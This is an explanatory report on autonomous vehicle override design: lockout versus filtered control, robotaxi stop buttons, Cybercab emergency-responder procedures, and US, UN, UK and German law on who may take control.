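Between instant release and complete lockout, a manufacturer can choose delayed release, which SAE International allows at Level 4. The system stays in control until the person has steered or braked deliberately for a few seconds. The delay prevents a falling bag from triggering a release and gives a startled passenger time to look around. It also makes the override useless in a sudden emergency, since a car at 40 mph travels 54 metres in three seconds. In the break-even condition, a delay lowers both *c* and *e*.

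Releasing the controls only at low speed reduces the harm of a mistake. A car at 10 mph has a sixteenth of the kinetic energy it has at 40 mph. The interlock can also require the person to pass a readiness check.

The system could also use the driver's record. Ríos Insua and colleagues suggest scoring the driver's performance in each takeover against the system's prediction, then updating the estimated chance that the driver will fall short. If the system initially treats every probability as equally likely, a driver who falls short in two of eight takeovers gets an estimate of 30%. This could work for the owner of a dual-mode vehicle, but not for a stranger in a robotaxi, who has no record.

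A third approach accepts the person's input but corrects it when it would cause a crash. In *A Parallel Autonomy Research Platform*, Naser, Dorhout and colleagues describe a Toyota Prius that they converted at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and tested on closed tracks. They spliced into the cables between the car's control sensors and its computers so that their own computer could read the driver's input and send different signals. Their computer can pass the input through unchanged, ignore it, or use a "shared controller" that alters it as little as possible, which they call parallel autonomy. To limit speed near obstacles, the software surrounds the planned path with a virtual bumper, part of which grows with the square of the car's speed.

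A filter has an advantage over lockout when the system has missed something in the car's path. If the car is heading for undetected debris and the occupant steers into an empty lane, the filter can allow the manoeuvre without detecting the debris, as long as it detects that the lane is empty. It fails if it wrongly classifies the lane as occupied, or if the occupant steers towards something the sensors have also missed.

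The MIT design is still meant for a car with a driver. When the system's confidence is low, it can do nothing and leave the human in charge, which Naser and colleagues argue should make it no worse than the human alone. That default is wrong if the person in the seat is a sleeping passenger. In the Prius's fully autonomous mode, any input from the wheel or pedals returns the car to manual control without a filter, because a safety driver is sitting there. A car without a safety driver would need the filter in that mode, and should keep the automation in control by default.

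The patent *Driver-initiated disengagement of autonomous vehicle controls* (2022) describes a button that removes reaction time by letting the occupant decide in advance. For example, the occupant might hold it down when a pedestrian approaches while the car is waiting at a red light. If the automation then tries to drive off, a separate safety unit immediately blocks the command; otherwise, nothing happens. The automation receives no signal that the button is down, so it carries on as usual. The unit can record the blocked commands for engineers to study.

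Accepting this input is rarely dangerous because the car stays where it is, though that would be a mistake on a railway crossing. Under the patent's claims, however, the safety unit blocks the car from moving only if there are obstacles around it, and the car's own recognition unit is there to detect them. If that unit has missed the pedestrian, the button may not work when the occupant needs it most. Blocking every attempt to move while the button is down would be more reliable.

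The table applies each design to three of the cases above, assuming that an alert person is in the driver's seat.

| Design | Mountain View: swerve towards a motorcycle | TuSimple: old steering command at 65 mph | San Francisco: car stopped at a junction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instant release | Collision | Driver limits the damage | Occupant drives clear |
| Full lockout | No collision, if Waymo's simulation is right | Truck keeps turning | Car stays put |
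| Two-second delay | Collision still possible | Probably too late | Occupant drives clear |
| Release below 10 mph | Same as lockout | Same as lockout | Occupant drives clear |
| Filtered input | Swerve blocked, if the filter tracks the motorcycle | Driver can steer back into the lane | Occupant drives clear |
| Switch armed in advance | No effect on a moving van | No effect on a moving truck | No help in driving clear |

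The delay would have worked badly in the Mountain View case because the motorcycle was gaining on the van by about three metres per second. Two seconds later, it would have been about six metres further forward relative to the van, probably alongside it.

Filtering does best in the table, but it is the hardest design to build, and each entry assumes that the filter perceives the road correctly. For a robotaxi with Waymo's record, the evidence favours refusing steering input at speed, accepting a demand to stop, and releasing the controls only after the car has stopped and the person has passed a readiness check. Nobody yet knows how often the software in a customer's car will be wrong during its first months of unsupervised driving. In such a car, filtered override looks safer than full lockout if a belted, alert driver is in the seat and the filter runs separately from the software it is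 supposed to correct.

### Control without hands on the wheel

Some people would object to lockout even if it prevented crashes, because they believe a human should always be able to take control of a machine. Philosophers have examined this idea as "meaningful human control", a phrase from the debate over autonomous weapons. The word "meaningful" distinguishes real influence from mere presence. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* points out that involving a human does not make that human effective, particularly when the system acts faster than people can.

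In *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, Firlej and Taeihagh (2020) distinguish direct control, such as the ability to override a machine's decision, from indirect control, which rests on how far people can trust the machine's performance. Locking out the person in the driver's seat removes direct control and relies on indirect control instead.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019) argue in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* that this can be a good exchange. They build on an earlier account with two conditions. "Tracking" requires the whole system, including vehicles, roads and rules, to respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people. "Tracing" requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and accept moral responsibility for its behaviour.

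Mecacci and Santoni de Sio arrange reasons on a scale. The intention to steer right is "proximal" because it is simple and close to the action. The plan to get home safely is more "distal", and laws and social norms are more distal still. One simple rule they give as an example is that the car should respond to a proximal reason only if it does not conflict with a more distal one. A passenger who wants to get home alive but is about to steer into a lorry has two conflicting reasons, and a car that ignores the wheel responds to the more important one. They conclude that more human intervention does not always increase meaningful control, and that better automation can increase it.

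The paper illustrates the rule with two fictional drivers. Lucy is driving by hand in fog when her car swerves around a wreck she has not seen. John's car is on autopilot when it reaches the same wreck, and he does not want to stop and help. He grabs the wheel and presses the accelerator, but the wheel spins loosely, the pedals do nothing, and the car pulls over. Lucy's car overrides her to serve her own goal, while John's overrides him for the sake of the crash victims. Locking the controls to protect passengers is closer to Lucy's case and easier to defend. The paper does not recommend John's car, and it leaves the question of which reasons should justify an override to public debate.

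One reply is that distance is a poor guide to a reason's importance. *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* argues that a system must track normative reasons, considerations that actually count in favour of an action, and that tracking the wrong kind of reason is morally problematic. A manufacturer's rule against leaving the lane is more distal than a passenger's urge to swerve, but the passenger has the better reason if a child is lying in the lane.

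A more practical difficulty is that the car may not detect the child. It will then classify the swerve as conflicting with a safe trip home and block it, so the rule gives the wrong result even though the passenger and the car have the same goal. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's example of poor tracking is the fatal Tesla crash of 2016, in which the sensors failed to recognise a lorry crossing the road. Their theory explains why a locked wheel can be compatible with human control, but whether a particular car should have one depends on how often its system is wrong when the person is right.

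*Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* warns that returning direct control to drivers also raises safety concerns and may not give them the kind of control that makes someone morally responsible. A passenger who wakes up, grabs the wheel and hits a motorcyclist has steered the car without understanding what it was doing.

Under the tracing condition, if a manufacturer chooses lockout, someone at the company must understand the system's limits and accept responsibility for the car's behaviour, because a passenger who cannot affect the car cannot answer for what it does. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio criticise the opposite arrangement, in which the manufacturer knows the limits but the driver, who does not, accepts the blame through the terms and conditions.

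## What can occupants and emergency crews do when the controls are locked?

A passenger in a car with locked steering can still request a stop by pressing a "pull over" button. Unlike turning the wheel, which commands a particular manoeuvre, pressing the button leaves the system to choose the lane, the braking and the stopping place. Whether using the button legally makes the passenger a driver is a separate question.

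Asking the car to pull over or stop takes no driving skill, so a drunk or blind passenger can do it. The weakness is that the software driving the car also carries out the request. When Tesla's robotaxi drove on the wrong side of the road in Austin, a request to pull over would have gone to the software that had put the car there. Stopping in the lane is simpler than pulling over because the software doesn't have to find a gap or a kerb, so there is a case for offering both options.

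### From button press to standstill

Suppose a passenger feels ill while the car is doing 65 mph in the middle lane of a three-lane motorway. A well-designed stop request would go roughly like this:

1. The passenger presses the button, and the car confirms the request with a light and a spoken message.
2. The system keeps driving but replaces the destination with the nearest acceptable stopping place.
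3. It searches its map and sensor data for one, ruling out places such as junctions and rail crossings.
4. It signals, waits for gaps, crosses to the hard shoulder and brakes.
5. It holds the brakes on and flashes its hazard lights. The car is now in a minimal risk condition.
6. It unlocks the doors, connects the passenger to a support agent, and stays put until someone authorises it to move.

If the car waits 10 seconds for gaps, takes 12 seconds to change lanes twice and then brakes gently (at 2 metres per second squared), it stops after about 37 seconds and 850 metres. The confirmation matters because a frightened passenger could conclude in that time that the button is broken.

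Hard braking would stop the car within five seconds and about 70 metres, but leave it standing in fast traffic. Let *r* be the risk per second of driving on, *S*₀ the risk of stopping here, and *S*₁ the risk of stopping at a better place *t* seconds ahead. Driving on is safer when

*r* × *t* < *S*₀ − *S*₁.

On a rail crossing, *S*₀ is very large and *t* is very small. A car moving at 10 mph covers 18 metres in four seconds, enough to clear a single track, so it should finish crossing before it stops. A tunnel may have no shoulder, and smoke collects there, so the car should normally drive out unless the fire or a queue of traffic is ahead.

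The car can estimate *S*₀ and *S*₁ better than most passengers. But *r* may depend on something only the passenger knows, such as smoke coming from under a seat. A single button cannot convey that, so passengers need a way to say how urgent the request is.

### What robotaxis offer their passengers

Tesla's Cybercab has two levels of urgency, which Tesla's *Cybercab Rider Guide* (2026) sets out.

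| Passenger's action during the ride | What the car is designed to do |
|---|---|
| Touches "Pull Over" on the screen or asks through the app | Stops at the roadside as soon as safely possible, which may take longer on a highway |
| Presses the STOP button between the ceiling lights | Makes a pull-over request, ends the ride and calls support |
| Lifts the door lever lightly | Keeps driving |
| Lifts the door lever all the way | Releases the door and stops in the lane as soon as safely possible; at high speed, it may pull over instead |

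The button marked STOP makes the car pull over, but the instructions for it are inconsistent. One page reserves it for emergencies, but another lists it as an option when there is no immediate danger. To request a stop in the lane, a passenger has to release a door while the car is moving. Tesla tells passengers to do this only in imminent danger and warns that ending a trip improperly can be fatal. Tesla could instead let passengers signal the same urgency by holding the STOP button for three seconds, which would keep the door shut.

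At high speed, letting the car pull over instead is sensible, since *S*₀ is large in a fast lane. But the passenger cannot know in advance which response they will get.

Waymo also offers a pull-over request on its passenger screens and in its app. Motional, which runs robotaxis based on the Hyundai Ioniq 5, has staff closer at hand. Its responder plan for Nevada (Motional, 2026) names them as the first contact, either in the front seat or in a car directly behind. Their help is easy to use, but a company that wants to save the cost of a driver cannot keep paying for it for long.

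Most robotaxi passengers who need human help speak to a remote agent over the car's speaker. The agent can reassure them, call an ambulance or, at some companies, help the car resolve a driving problem. Waymo's remote staff provide information when the software requests it, but the software still does the driving. Tesla's staff can move a stuck car remotely.

Remote help is weakest when many cars need it at once. After the San Francisco power cut, Waymo said that a spike in requests from cars for staff to confirm what to do at dark traffic lights had added to the delays. As an invented example, suppose 40 agents each take 30 seconds per request. They would clear 80 requests a minute, so if 300 cars sent requests at the same time, the last would wait almost four minutes. A request to stop a car should therefore never have to wait for an agent's approval.

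Waymo's current cars and Tesla's Model Y robotaxis still have a steering wheel. Waymo bars riders from the driver's seat, which prevents most accidental contact. If someone reaches over and pulls the wheel anyway, a locked car should hold its course, since the pull is a poor steering command, and tell them to let go. The car should also call support, because the pull is decent evidence that something is wrong. If the car has a steering shaft, a hard pull can still turn it, so the car should slow down and look for somewhere to stop as well.

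MOIA America's *First Responder Interaction Plan* describes electric doors that unlock automatically when a crash sets off the airbags. The Cybercab's doors also unlock after a collision, but may fail to if the low-voltage supply is damaged. The door lever still works mechanically in that case, though the door is heavy and its window may shatter.

### When a screen is no control at all

Blind and low-vision passengers may be unable to find a "Pull Over" icon on a flat screen. In *Designing for Dignity while Driving*, Ma, Gomez and colleagues (2025) took 16 blind and low-vision people in Australia on a 50-minute drive in a people carrier. A human driver simulated an automated vehicle by not speaking to the participants, who discussed what they needed during the drive.

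They mostly used "control" to mean having a say in decisions. One wanted to ask for another route if there was an accident ahead. They also wanted explanations for surprises such as hard braking, but only when they asked, because constant commentary caused stress or felt patronising. Most often they preferred to communicate by voice. Ma and colleagues also cite an earlier navigation study in which voice with touch feedback was not significantly better than voice alone.

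Participants worried more about doors than about mechanical failure. They wanted reliable ways to find the handle and to know whether a door was locked, and one feared being locked in after a crash. Automatic doors, though convenient for sighted people, could swing into someone who expected them to be closed.

This is good evidence of what some blind passengers want, but it does not show what they can use in an emergency. The groups were small, and nobody had to stop the vehicle or escape from it. A useful follow-up would time blind and sighted passengers as they request a stop and get out of an unfamiliar car, with the power on and off.

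The Cybercab has two controls that passengers can find by touch, the STOP button and the door lever. But someone has to tell a blind rider where they are, and the lever responds differently to a light pull and a full one. To make an ordinary request to pull over, riders can use the touchscreen or a phone app, but the app helps a blind rider only if it works with the phone's screen reader. Tesla doesn't list spoken requests among the ways to stop a ride.

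Adding voice commands for stopping would be fairly low-risk, because a car that wrongly detects "stop" only pulls over unnecessarily. But voice should not be the only option, because it fails deaf passengers, people who cannot speak clearly, and anyone in a noisy cabin. A raised button in a standard place, with spoken and visible confirmation, would serve more people than any one of these features alone.

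### The joystick on the Cybercab's screen

In early September 2026, days after the Cybercab entered service in Austin, two riders found that its touchscreen could show manual driving controls. *Tesla Cybercab has a hidden virtual joystick to drive it manually* (Lambert, 2026) describes one rider's video, in which the left of the screen had a virtual joystick, a prompt to close the cabin doors, and buttons for the doors and for support. The right showed the view from the car's cameras, although the side images seemed frozen on a charging station the car had already left.

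Jalopnik's *Instead Of A Steering Wheel, The Tesla Cybercab Uses An On-Screen Joystick* (2026) reports that neither rider could move the car. The car displayed the wrong screen, but something still blocked the input. The videos don't show whether that was a missing authorisation, an open door or another safeguard.

TechSpot's *Tesla's Cybercab has no steering wheel or pedals* reported on 9 September that Tesla had not publicly shown or discussed this screen. But Tesla had told emergency crews that they could use onboard controls. SchwarzTech's *Don't Get in a Crash in a Cybercab* quotes Tesla's responder plan as saying that crews can move a car by hand if it is in the roadway or a dangerous position.

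| | From Tesla's documents | From videos and other people |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Uniformed responders, once Tesla has checked their identity | Two riders saw the screen but could not drive |
| Purpose | Moving the car briefly to a safer place | Depots, tight spots and charging stations (inferred) |
| Speed | A 5 mph limit, but for rolling or pushing the car | "Some limitations on speed", according to Austin's fire chief, with no figure |

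*Firefighters Say There's a Glaring Issue With Tesla's Cybercab* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes an NBC interview in which fire chief Matthew McElearney confirmed that the car's manual controls are on the touchscreen. He said they need power, take some training to use, and may not work for someone with gloves or dirty hands. The worry was a car that "zigs when it's supposed to zag". He wants federal regulators to require steering wheels.

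Touchscreen steering is weak because the driver gets no feedback through the glass about how far the front wheels have turned. Frozen camera images would make this worse if they persisted while someone was driving. A permanent steering wheel would bring back the problem of passengers grabbing it. A small physical controller behind a locked panel would give crews something to hold while keeping it out of passengers' reach.

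### How crews stop, disable and move a driverless car

Police also begin by requesting a stop. According to the responder plan quoted in The Autopian's *The First Responder's Guide To The Tesla Cybercab Was Released*, the Cybercab is designed to detect an emergency vehicle behind it with lights and sirens on, then park at the first safe place. It should also respond to clear hand signals and follow a path marked by cones.

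A parked Cybercab may start driving again. Tesla's *Cybercab 2026+ Emergency Response Guide* (2026) therefore tells crews to ask the company's support line to immobilise the car, then "cage" it by placing obstacles on every side where its cameras can see them. Crews then chock the wheels and prop a door open. The car is designed not to drive with a door open or after a passenger unbuckles. If nobody answers the support line, crews should cage the car before they touch it.

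Unlike chocks, caging relies on the software to detect the obstacles and avoid hitting them, so it is least reliable if faulty perception caused the incident.

The hazard lights are a poor guide to whether the car might move. In the plan that The Autopian quotes, rapid flashing means that autonomous mode is off. But the lights also flash rapidly when the car has a connection or hardware fault and is trying to pull over, which means it may still be driving itself. A firefighter could therefore wrongly conclude that autonomous mode is off, which is another case of mode confusion. Tesla advises crews never to assume that the car will stay still and to wait for its staff to confirm that autonomous driving is off.

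A crew disables the car fully by cutting a loop of low-voltage cable, which isolates the high-voltage battery. The main loop is under the bonnet. Under Tesla's procedure, support staff release the bonnet remotely if the car has power, or send a team if that fails. A second loop is behind the cabin trim, and a crew can cut its way to it without Tesla's help.

A crew facing a stalled but undamaged Cybercab in a live lane should usually move it before disabling it, because removing low-voltage power also removes the touchscreen, the outside speakers and the ability to roll the car. With power on and the car in neutral, the crew can push it a short distance, but the parking brake comes on above 5 mph. The joystick is least likely to work after a serious crash, when the crew most needs the road clear, because the screen may be dead and the wheels locked. In that case, the crew has to lift all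 four wheels off the ground, since the motor can overheat if they turn.

### Who authorises manual driving

A responder who wants to drive the Cybercab must be in uniform and show a badge or official identification to a camera on the door pillar. A Tesla employee checks the identification and grants access to the controls. Under its *Robotaxi First Responder Interaction Plan*, which covers its robotaxis generally, Tesla also asks callers for their name, agency, badge number and location, and the car's number plate or identification number. A passenger or thief who finds the joystick screen should therefore get no further than the two riders did.

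This protection depends on a working camera, a data connection and an employee who answers. A flood or a large fire could remove all three. A master key that worked offline would solve that problem, but one stolen copy could unlock every car in the fleet. A better compromise would let crews immobilise any car offline but require online approval to drive it. The approval should cover one car, expire after a few minutes, cap the speed near walking pace and record who used it. The car should also need new authorisation before it drives itself again, so that it cannot drive off while a firefighter is still leaning through the door.

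Crews must also learn a different procedure for each fleet. Texas requires commercial operators to file a responder plan, according to TxDMV's *Law Enforcement Support for Automated Vehicle Authorization Regulation* (2026). By February 2026, Texas DPS's *Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) listed 18 such plans from 16 companies, including Waymo, Zoox and several truck makers. Tesla trained Austin's responders before the Cybercab launched, according to Axios' *Feds probe Tesla's Cybercabs; Texas takes back seat* (2026). But a crew on a rural motorway may meet a vehicle it has never seen. A common way to immobilise any driverless vehicle would help that crew more than another fleet-specific plan.

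### California's rules and the draft UN guidance

Since 2018, California has required companies that test without a driver to give police and fire services a plan that explains how to contact the company, recognise autonomous mode and switch it off where possible, and remove the vehicle from the road. Assembly Bill 1777, which took effect in July 2026, also requires a dedicated emergency telephone line. Each driverless car must also have a two-way voice link so that a responder beside it can talk to a remote operator.

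Under the same law, emergency officials can send a company an electronic boundary around an incident. The company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area. A car at 25 mph covers 1.3 kilometres in that time, so officials need to draw a wide boundary. Crews also still need a way to turn back a car that has already arrived.

In April 2026, the United Kingdom proposed guidance on how automated vehicles should handle instructions from "road safety agents", such as police officers. The proposal would amend a draft document that explains new UN rules without adding obligations. According to the summary on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation, the system should have strategies to detect and respond to these instructions, which may come through lights, sirens, speech or written signs. For example, an agent might instruct a vehicle to pull over, give way,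 move out of the way or avoid a particular road.

The manufacturer could meet part of this in other ways, such as remote intervention or letting the agent drive. Tesla's badge check and joystick seem to fit the last option. The proposal would also let a car with a fallback-ready user hand control to that person, who can understand an officer's shouted instruction more easily than software can.

Cars that obey gestures from the roadside will also receive them from impostors. Stopping by mistake does little harm, although a robber could exploit it. An instruction to drive through a red light or onto a closed road can do far more harm, so a car should require stronger evidence, such as a marked police vehicle or confirmation from its operator, before following it.

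## What does the law require, and who answers for an override?

A manufacturer that locks the steering wheel during a driverless trip may break a law meant to keep people in charge of the car. California's 2012 statute on autonomous vehicles, passed when these cars still had test drivers, requires that the person operating the car be able to take control. The state has since licensed robotaxis in which nobody can take control.

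### California's override clause

Section 38750 of the California Vehicle Code requires an autonomous vehicle to "allow the operator to take control in multiple manners", including through the brake, the accelerator pedal or the steering wheel. The vehicle must also alert the operator that the automation has disengaged. If the automation fails, the vehicle must alert the operator and either require them to take over or, if they do not or cannot, be able to come to a complete stop.

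The clause is still law. The California Legislature's *AB 1777* (2024) added the emergency telephone line and the two-minute rule for clearing an area. It also amended the section containing the clause, but left the override wording in place.

The clause's requirements depend on who counts as the operator. The statute defines the operator as the person in the driver's seat or, if the seat is empty, whoever "causes the autonomous technology to engage". In a Waymo car, that could be the company or the passenger who starts the ride, and neither can reach the pedals. A literal reading of the clause would make driverless taxis very hard to license.

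California's regulators have not read it that way. Another part of the statute lets the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) write rules for cars without a driver inside, and the DMV has offered driverless permits since 2018. These permits rely on other safeguards, such as a communication link with a remote operator and the ability to reach a minimal risk condition. In 2023 the DMV let Zoox test a vehicle with no steering wheel or pedals on public roads. A company needs federal permission to leave out the controls, as Firlej and Taeihagh note in their survey of state rules, so California largely leaves that decision to the federal government.

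The legislature has been more cautious. California Vehicle Code section 38755 authorises a trial of cars with no steering wheel or pedals, at under 35 mph, in a business park and at a former naval weapons station. It does so "notwithstanding Section 38750", which suggests that lawmakers thought the older section ruled out such cars. But that section also required a test driver in the driver's seat, and the exception may have been meant to lift that requirement instead.

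The conflict is sharpest in a customer's dual-mode car. The owner sits in the driver's seat and is therefore the operator, even during a driverless trip. A car that ignored the owner's steering, braking and accelerating until it parked would seem to violate the plain words of the clause. The California DMV probably cannot waive the clause by regulation. Its *Order to Adopt Article 3.7 Regulations*, which contains the new testing rules, allows autonomous vehicles only as section 38750 permits, as do its proposed deployment rules.

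Manufacturers have some room in how they comply. The clause sets no maximum force or delay, so a car that released the wheel after two seconds, or filtered out dangerous steering, might comply. A car that locked the wheel but let the owner take over with the brake and a button might also comply, because the clause joins its list of controls with "or". A "pull over" button alone probably would not, since asking the car to stop is different from taking control of it. No published court decision seems to settle these questions.

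### Rules in other states

Firlej and Taeihagh sorted state rules into four groups, using documents from 2012 to 2018.

| Approach | Examples in the survey | Effect on a lockout |
|---|---|---|
| No rule on whether a human driver is needed | New Jersey, New Hampshire, Montana | Unclear |
| Manual override at any time, with a licensed driver in the seat | Illinois, Connecticut, Washington D.C. | Appears to forbid it |
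| Remote human operator instead of a driver in the car | California | Allowed in practice for robotaxis |
| No human driver required | Florida, Michigan, Tennessee, Arizona, Georgia | Generally allowed |

The survey covers the first wave of legislation, so a manufacturer would have to check each state's current law. The second group of laws had the strictest wording but did not specify which driving tasks the human had to perform or when. Firlej and Taeihagh conclude that the states were mainly interested in safety and regarded the human driver as a temporary backup. On that view, an override rule has served its purpose once the automation no longer needs a backup, but it stays in force until the state repeals it.

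Federal law could displace these rules. A state may not enforce its own standard on an aspect of vehicle safety that a federal standard covers, unless the two are identical. No federal standard covers the override of automated driving, so states are free to act. If NHTSA wrote a standard that permitted lockouts, California might no longer be able to enforce its clause against a car that met that standard.

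### US federal standards and missing controls

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, without government approval before sale, and NHTSA investigates defects and violations afterwards. Many of these standards assume a driver with controls. The brake standard, for example, requires a foot control. In 2016 NHTSA told Google that the agency could treat a self-driving computer as the "driver" under several standards, but could not remove the foot control requirement by interpretation. Google would need an exemption or a change to the rule.

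NHTSA solved part of the problem in 2022 by rewriting its crash protection standards to cover vehicles without manual controls. Under the new definitions, a driver's seat is one that gives immediate access to controls for steering or speed. The left front seat of a car with a folding wheel is therefore a driver's seat when the wheel is extended and a passenger seat when the wheel is folded out of reach. The manufacturer has to protect the occupant in both cases, although the airbag may need to deploy from a different place.

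Federal law forbids manufacturers, dealers and repair shops from knowingly making a required safety device inoperative. It is debatable whether a brake pedal that does nothing during a driverless trip counts as inoperative, since it works again in manual mode. The AV START Act, a 2017 Senate bill that never became law, would have let manufacturers disable the controls while the automation was driving.

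In September 2025 NHTSA announced three rulemakings to adapt its requirements on gear selectors, windscreen wiping and defrosting, and lighting to automated vehicles without manual controls. It has also sought comments, in its *Notice and Request for Comment*, on research into how 81 federal standards apply to such vehicles. In January 2026 it asked which standards no longer serve a useful safety purpose, according to *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026), an overview by the law firm Covington.

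Until the standards change, a manufacturer whose design cannot meet them needs an exemption like Zoox's. The statute caps this type of exemption at 2,500 vehicles in any 12-month period, which is enough for a taxi service in a few cities but not for a mass-market car. A dual-mode car with ordinary controls can avoid the cap, which gives manufacturers a reason to keep the steering wheel even if they would prefer to lock it.

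None of these measures specifies when a car must yield control to a person. On 31 July 2026, NHTSA opened a consultation on updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving. The updated guidance may include chapters on the human–machine interface and driverless deployment, and the comment period is due to close a year later, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). The guidance would not bind manufacturers or displace a state's override clause.

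### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted two sets of rules on automated driving. Their technical content is largely the same, but they belong to different treaties, which determine where each applies.

| | Global Technical Regulation 26 | UN Regulation 185 |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 1998 Agreement | 1958 Agreement |
| Who takes part | Includes the United States, China, the EU, Japan and the UK | Includes the EU, Japan and the UK, but not the United States or China |
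| Effect | Each country starts its own process to put the rules into national law | Authorities approve vehicles, and participating countries recognise the approvals |
| Status in early December 2026 | Established, but not binding on manufacturers by itself | Not yet in force |

Twelve parties, including the United States and China, voted for the Global Technical Regulation and three abstained, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). The American vote did not change US law. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that a country that decides it cannot adopt such a regulation notifies the forum in writing and gives its reasons.

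Regulation 185 is due to take effect in late January 2027, later than early news reports suggested. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that it was expected to enter into force in about a month. But the formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. The regulation takes effect at the end of that period unless more than a fifth of them object.

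The rules divide automated driving features into two types. ADSF-1 features need a fallback user, as conditional mode does, while ADSF-2 features do not, although people may be in the car. Both types must aim to stop somewhere safe and lawful when the car leaves its operational design domain, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026). As with SAE levels, one car can have features of both types.

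**Transfer of control.** Before an ADSF-1 feature hands over control, it must check that the fallback user is ready (AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by a vehicle security company). The rules call a ready user "suitably engaged". Signs of this include touching the steering wheel and looking at the area relevant to driving. Draft guidance from the spring divides that area into the windscreen, side windows, mirrors and instrument display, one or more of which may be relevant in a given situation (GlobalAutoRegs).

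Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), all participants in the drafting group, think the handover rules need more work. In October 2026 they proposed that the car reduce its control gradually as the user takes over, and take control back if the vehicle becomes unsafe. If the user still isn't engaged when the time runs out, the car would cancel the handover and stop. If the user had started the handover, the car could instead keep driving, but would have to give the reason for refusing the handover.

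The readiness check offers some protection against unintended input, since a sleeper slumped on the wheel is touching it but not looking at the road. A list of working papers on GlobalAutoRegs shows that the drafters also considered separate clauses on the "suppression of controls" during 2025. In the October proposals, the same five participants warn that a reader could take the adopted text to mean that the car must begin a handover whenever the user asks for one. They want an ADSF-2 feature to begin one only if it can establish that the person is available to drive.

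That change affects lockouts. Under the first reading, a fully autonomous car would have to start handing control to a drunk passenger who asked for it, and rely on a later check to stop the handover. Under the second, the car could refuse at once.

**Vehicles without controls.** At the same meeting, the forum amended about 90 older regulations so that they also work for automated vehicles, including those without traditional controls. For example, GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R55*, a proposal on towing couplings, exempts two new subcategories, X and Y, from provisions on manual driving controls, but no other automated vehicles. A similar proposal would apply the ordinary rules to a dual-mode car in manual mode and the automated-driving rules when the system is active. The car's steering wheel would therefore have to meet the same requirements as any other car's whenever a person drives.

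The new rules do not set objective, quantitative performance requirements, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Instead, a manufacturer presents a safety case, a documented argument that its system is safe enough. This approach suits lockouts, because the right design depends on how often a particular system is wrong when its occupant is right. But it also relies heavily on whoever checks the argument. Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, warned NHTSA that without independent assessment, a safety case could become a paperwork exercise in which the manufacturer alone decides whether its car is safe.

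### When a passenger becomes the driver in Britain and Germany

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 ties legal responsibility to the feature in use. The UK government's *Call for Evidence Developing AV Regulatory Framework* describes two kinds of authorised feature. One kind needs a "user-in-charge", a person who is able to control the car but isn't doing so, while the other treats everyone aboard as a passenger. In both cases, a company designated as the Authorised Self-Driving Entity is responsible for how the car drives. The government plans to bring the whole scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

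While the feature is driving, a user-in-charge is immune from prosecution for offences such as speeding or dangerous driving. They lose this immunity when they take control and become the driver again, or when the transition period after a takeover request runs out, even if they have not touched the wheel. Someone who sleeps through the request can therefore become liable as a driver, although the car must still be able to deal with their failure to respond.

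A user-in-charge must not be drunk. In a paper on the Scottish Law Commission's website, the law commissions for England and Wales and for Scotland, which designed the scheme, concluded that users-in-charge should be qualified and fit to drive. Someone who has drunk too much to drive needs a car with the other kind of feature, which works without a user-in-charge.

One of Germany's two regimes, a 2017 law on conditionally automated driving, counts the person who activates the system as the driver, even while the car steers. The driver may turn their attention away from the road but must take over without delay when the car signals them to, or when the system obviously can no longer handle the driving. The law also requires that the driver be able to override or switch off the system at any time.

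A 2021 German law covers autonomous driving, without a driver, in approved areas. A "technical supervisor", who may be in a control room, must be able to approve manoeuvres and switch the system off. The occupants must also be able to switch it off at any time, but the car then brings itself to a minimal risk condition rather than giving them control. Germany therefore lets the driver of a conditionally automated car override the system, but lets a passenger in an autonomous car only stop it. This is close to what the evidence on robotaxis supports, and it avoids California's difficulty of applying one clause to both cases.

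EU rules on approving vehicles also apply in Germany. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) originally let dual-mode vehicles switch between manual and fully automated driving only at a standstill. In a car that followed that rule, a passenger who pulled the steering wheel while the car was moving would not become the driver.

### A drunk owner grabs the wheel

Suppose the owner of a dual-mode car leaves a bar well over the alcohol limit, sits in the driver's seat and tells the car to drive home in fully autonomous mode. At 40 mph, the owner mistakes a shadow for a dog and pulls the wheel left. A car that locks its controls in this mode would hold its course, but one that allows an override would let the owner steer into a cyclist.

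| Where | Controls locked | Controls released |
|---|---|---|
| California | Probably not driving, though the lock may breach section 38750 | Drunk driving |
| Florida | Uncertain, because the offence also covers being in control of a car | Drunk driving |
| Britain | Passenger, with some risk of being "in charge" while drunk | Drunk driving |
| Germany | Passenger, if the trip meets the 2021 law | Drunk driving |

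The law is clear for the right-hand column. In all four places, a person who steers a moving car is driving it, and the fact that the computer was driving a second earlier can at most reduce the sentence. The manufacturer may also be liable, because a car sold to take drunk people home should not have let them take over the steering.

In the case of the locked car, the result depends on how each place defines the offence. California's law forbids a drunk person to "drive a vehicle", and the state's Supreme Court held in *Mercer v. Department of Motor Vehicles* (1991) that driving requires a deliberate movement of the vehicle. The owner's pull caused no movement, but a prosecutor could still argue that the owner moved the car deliberately by telling it to go home, and no court has clearly ruled that out.

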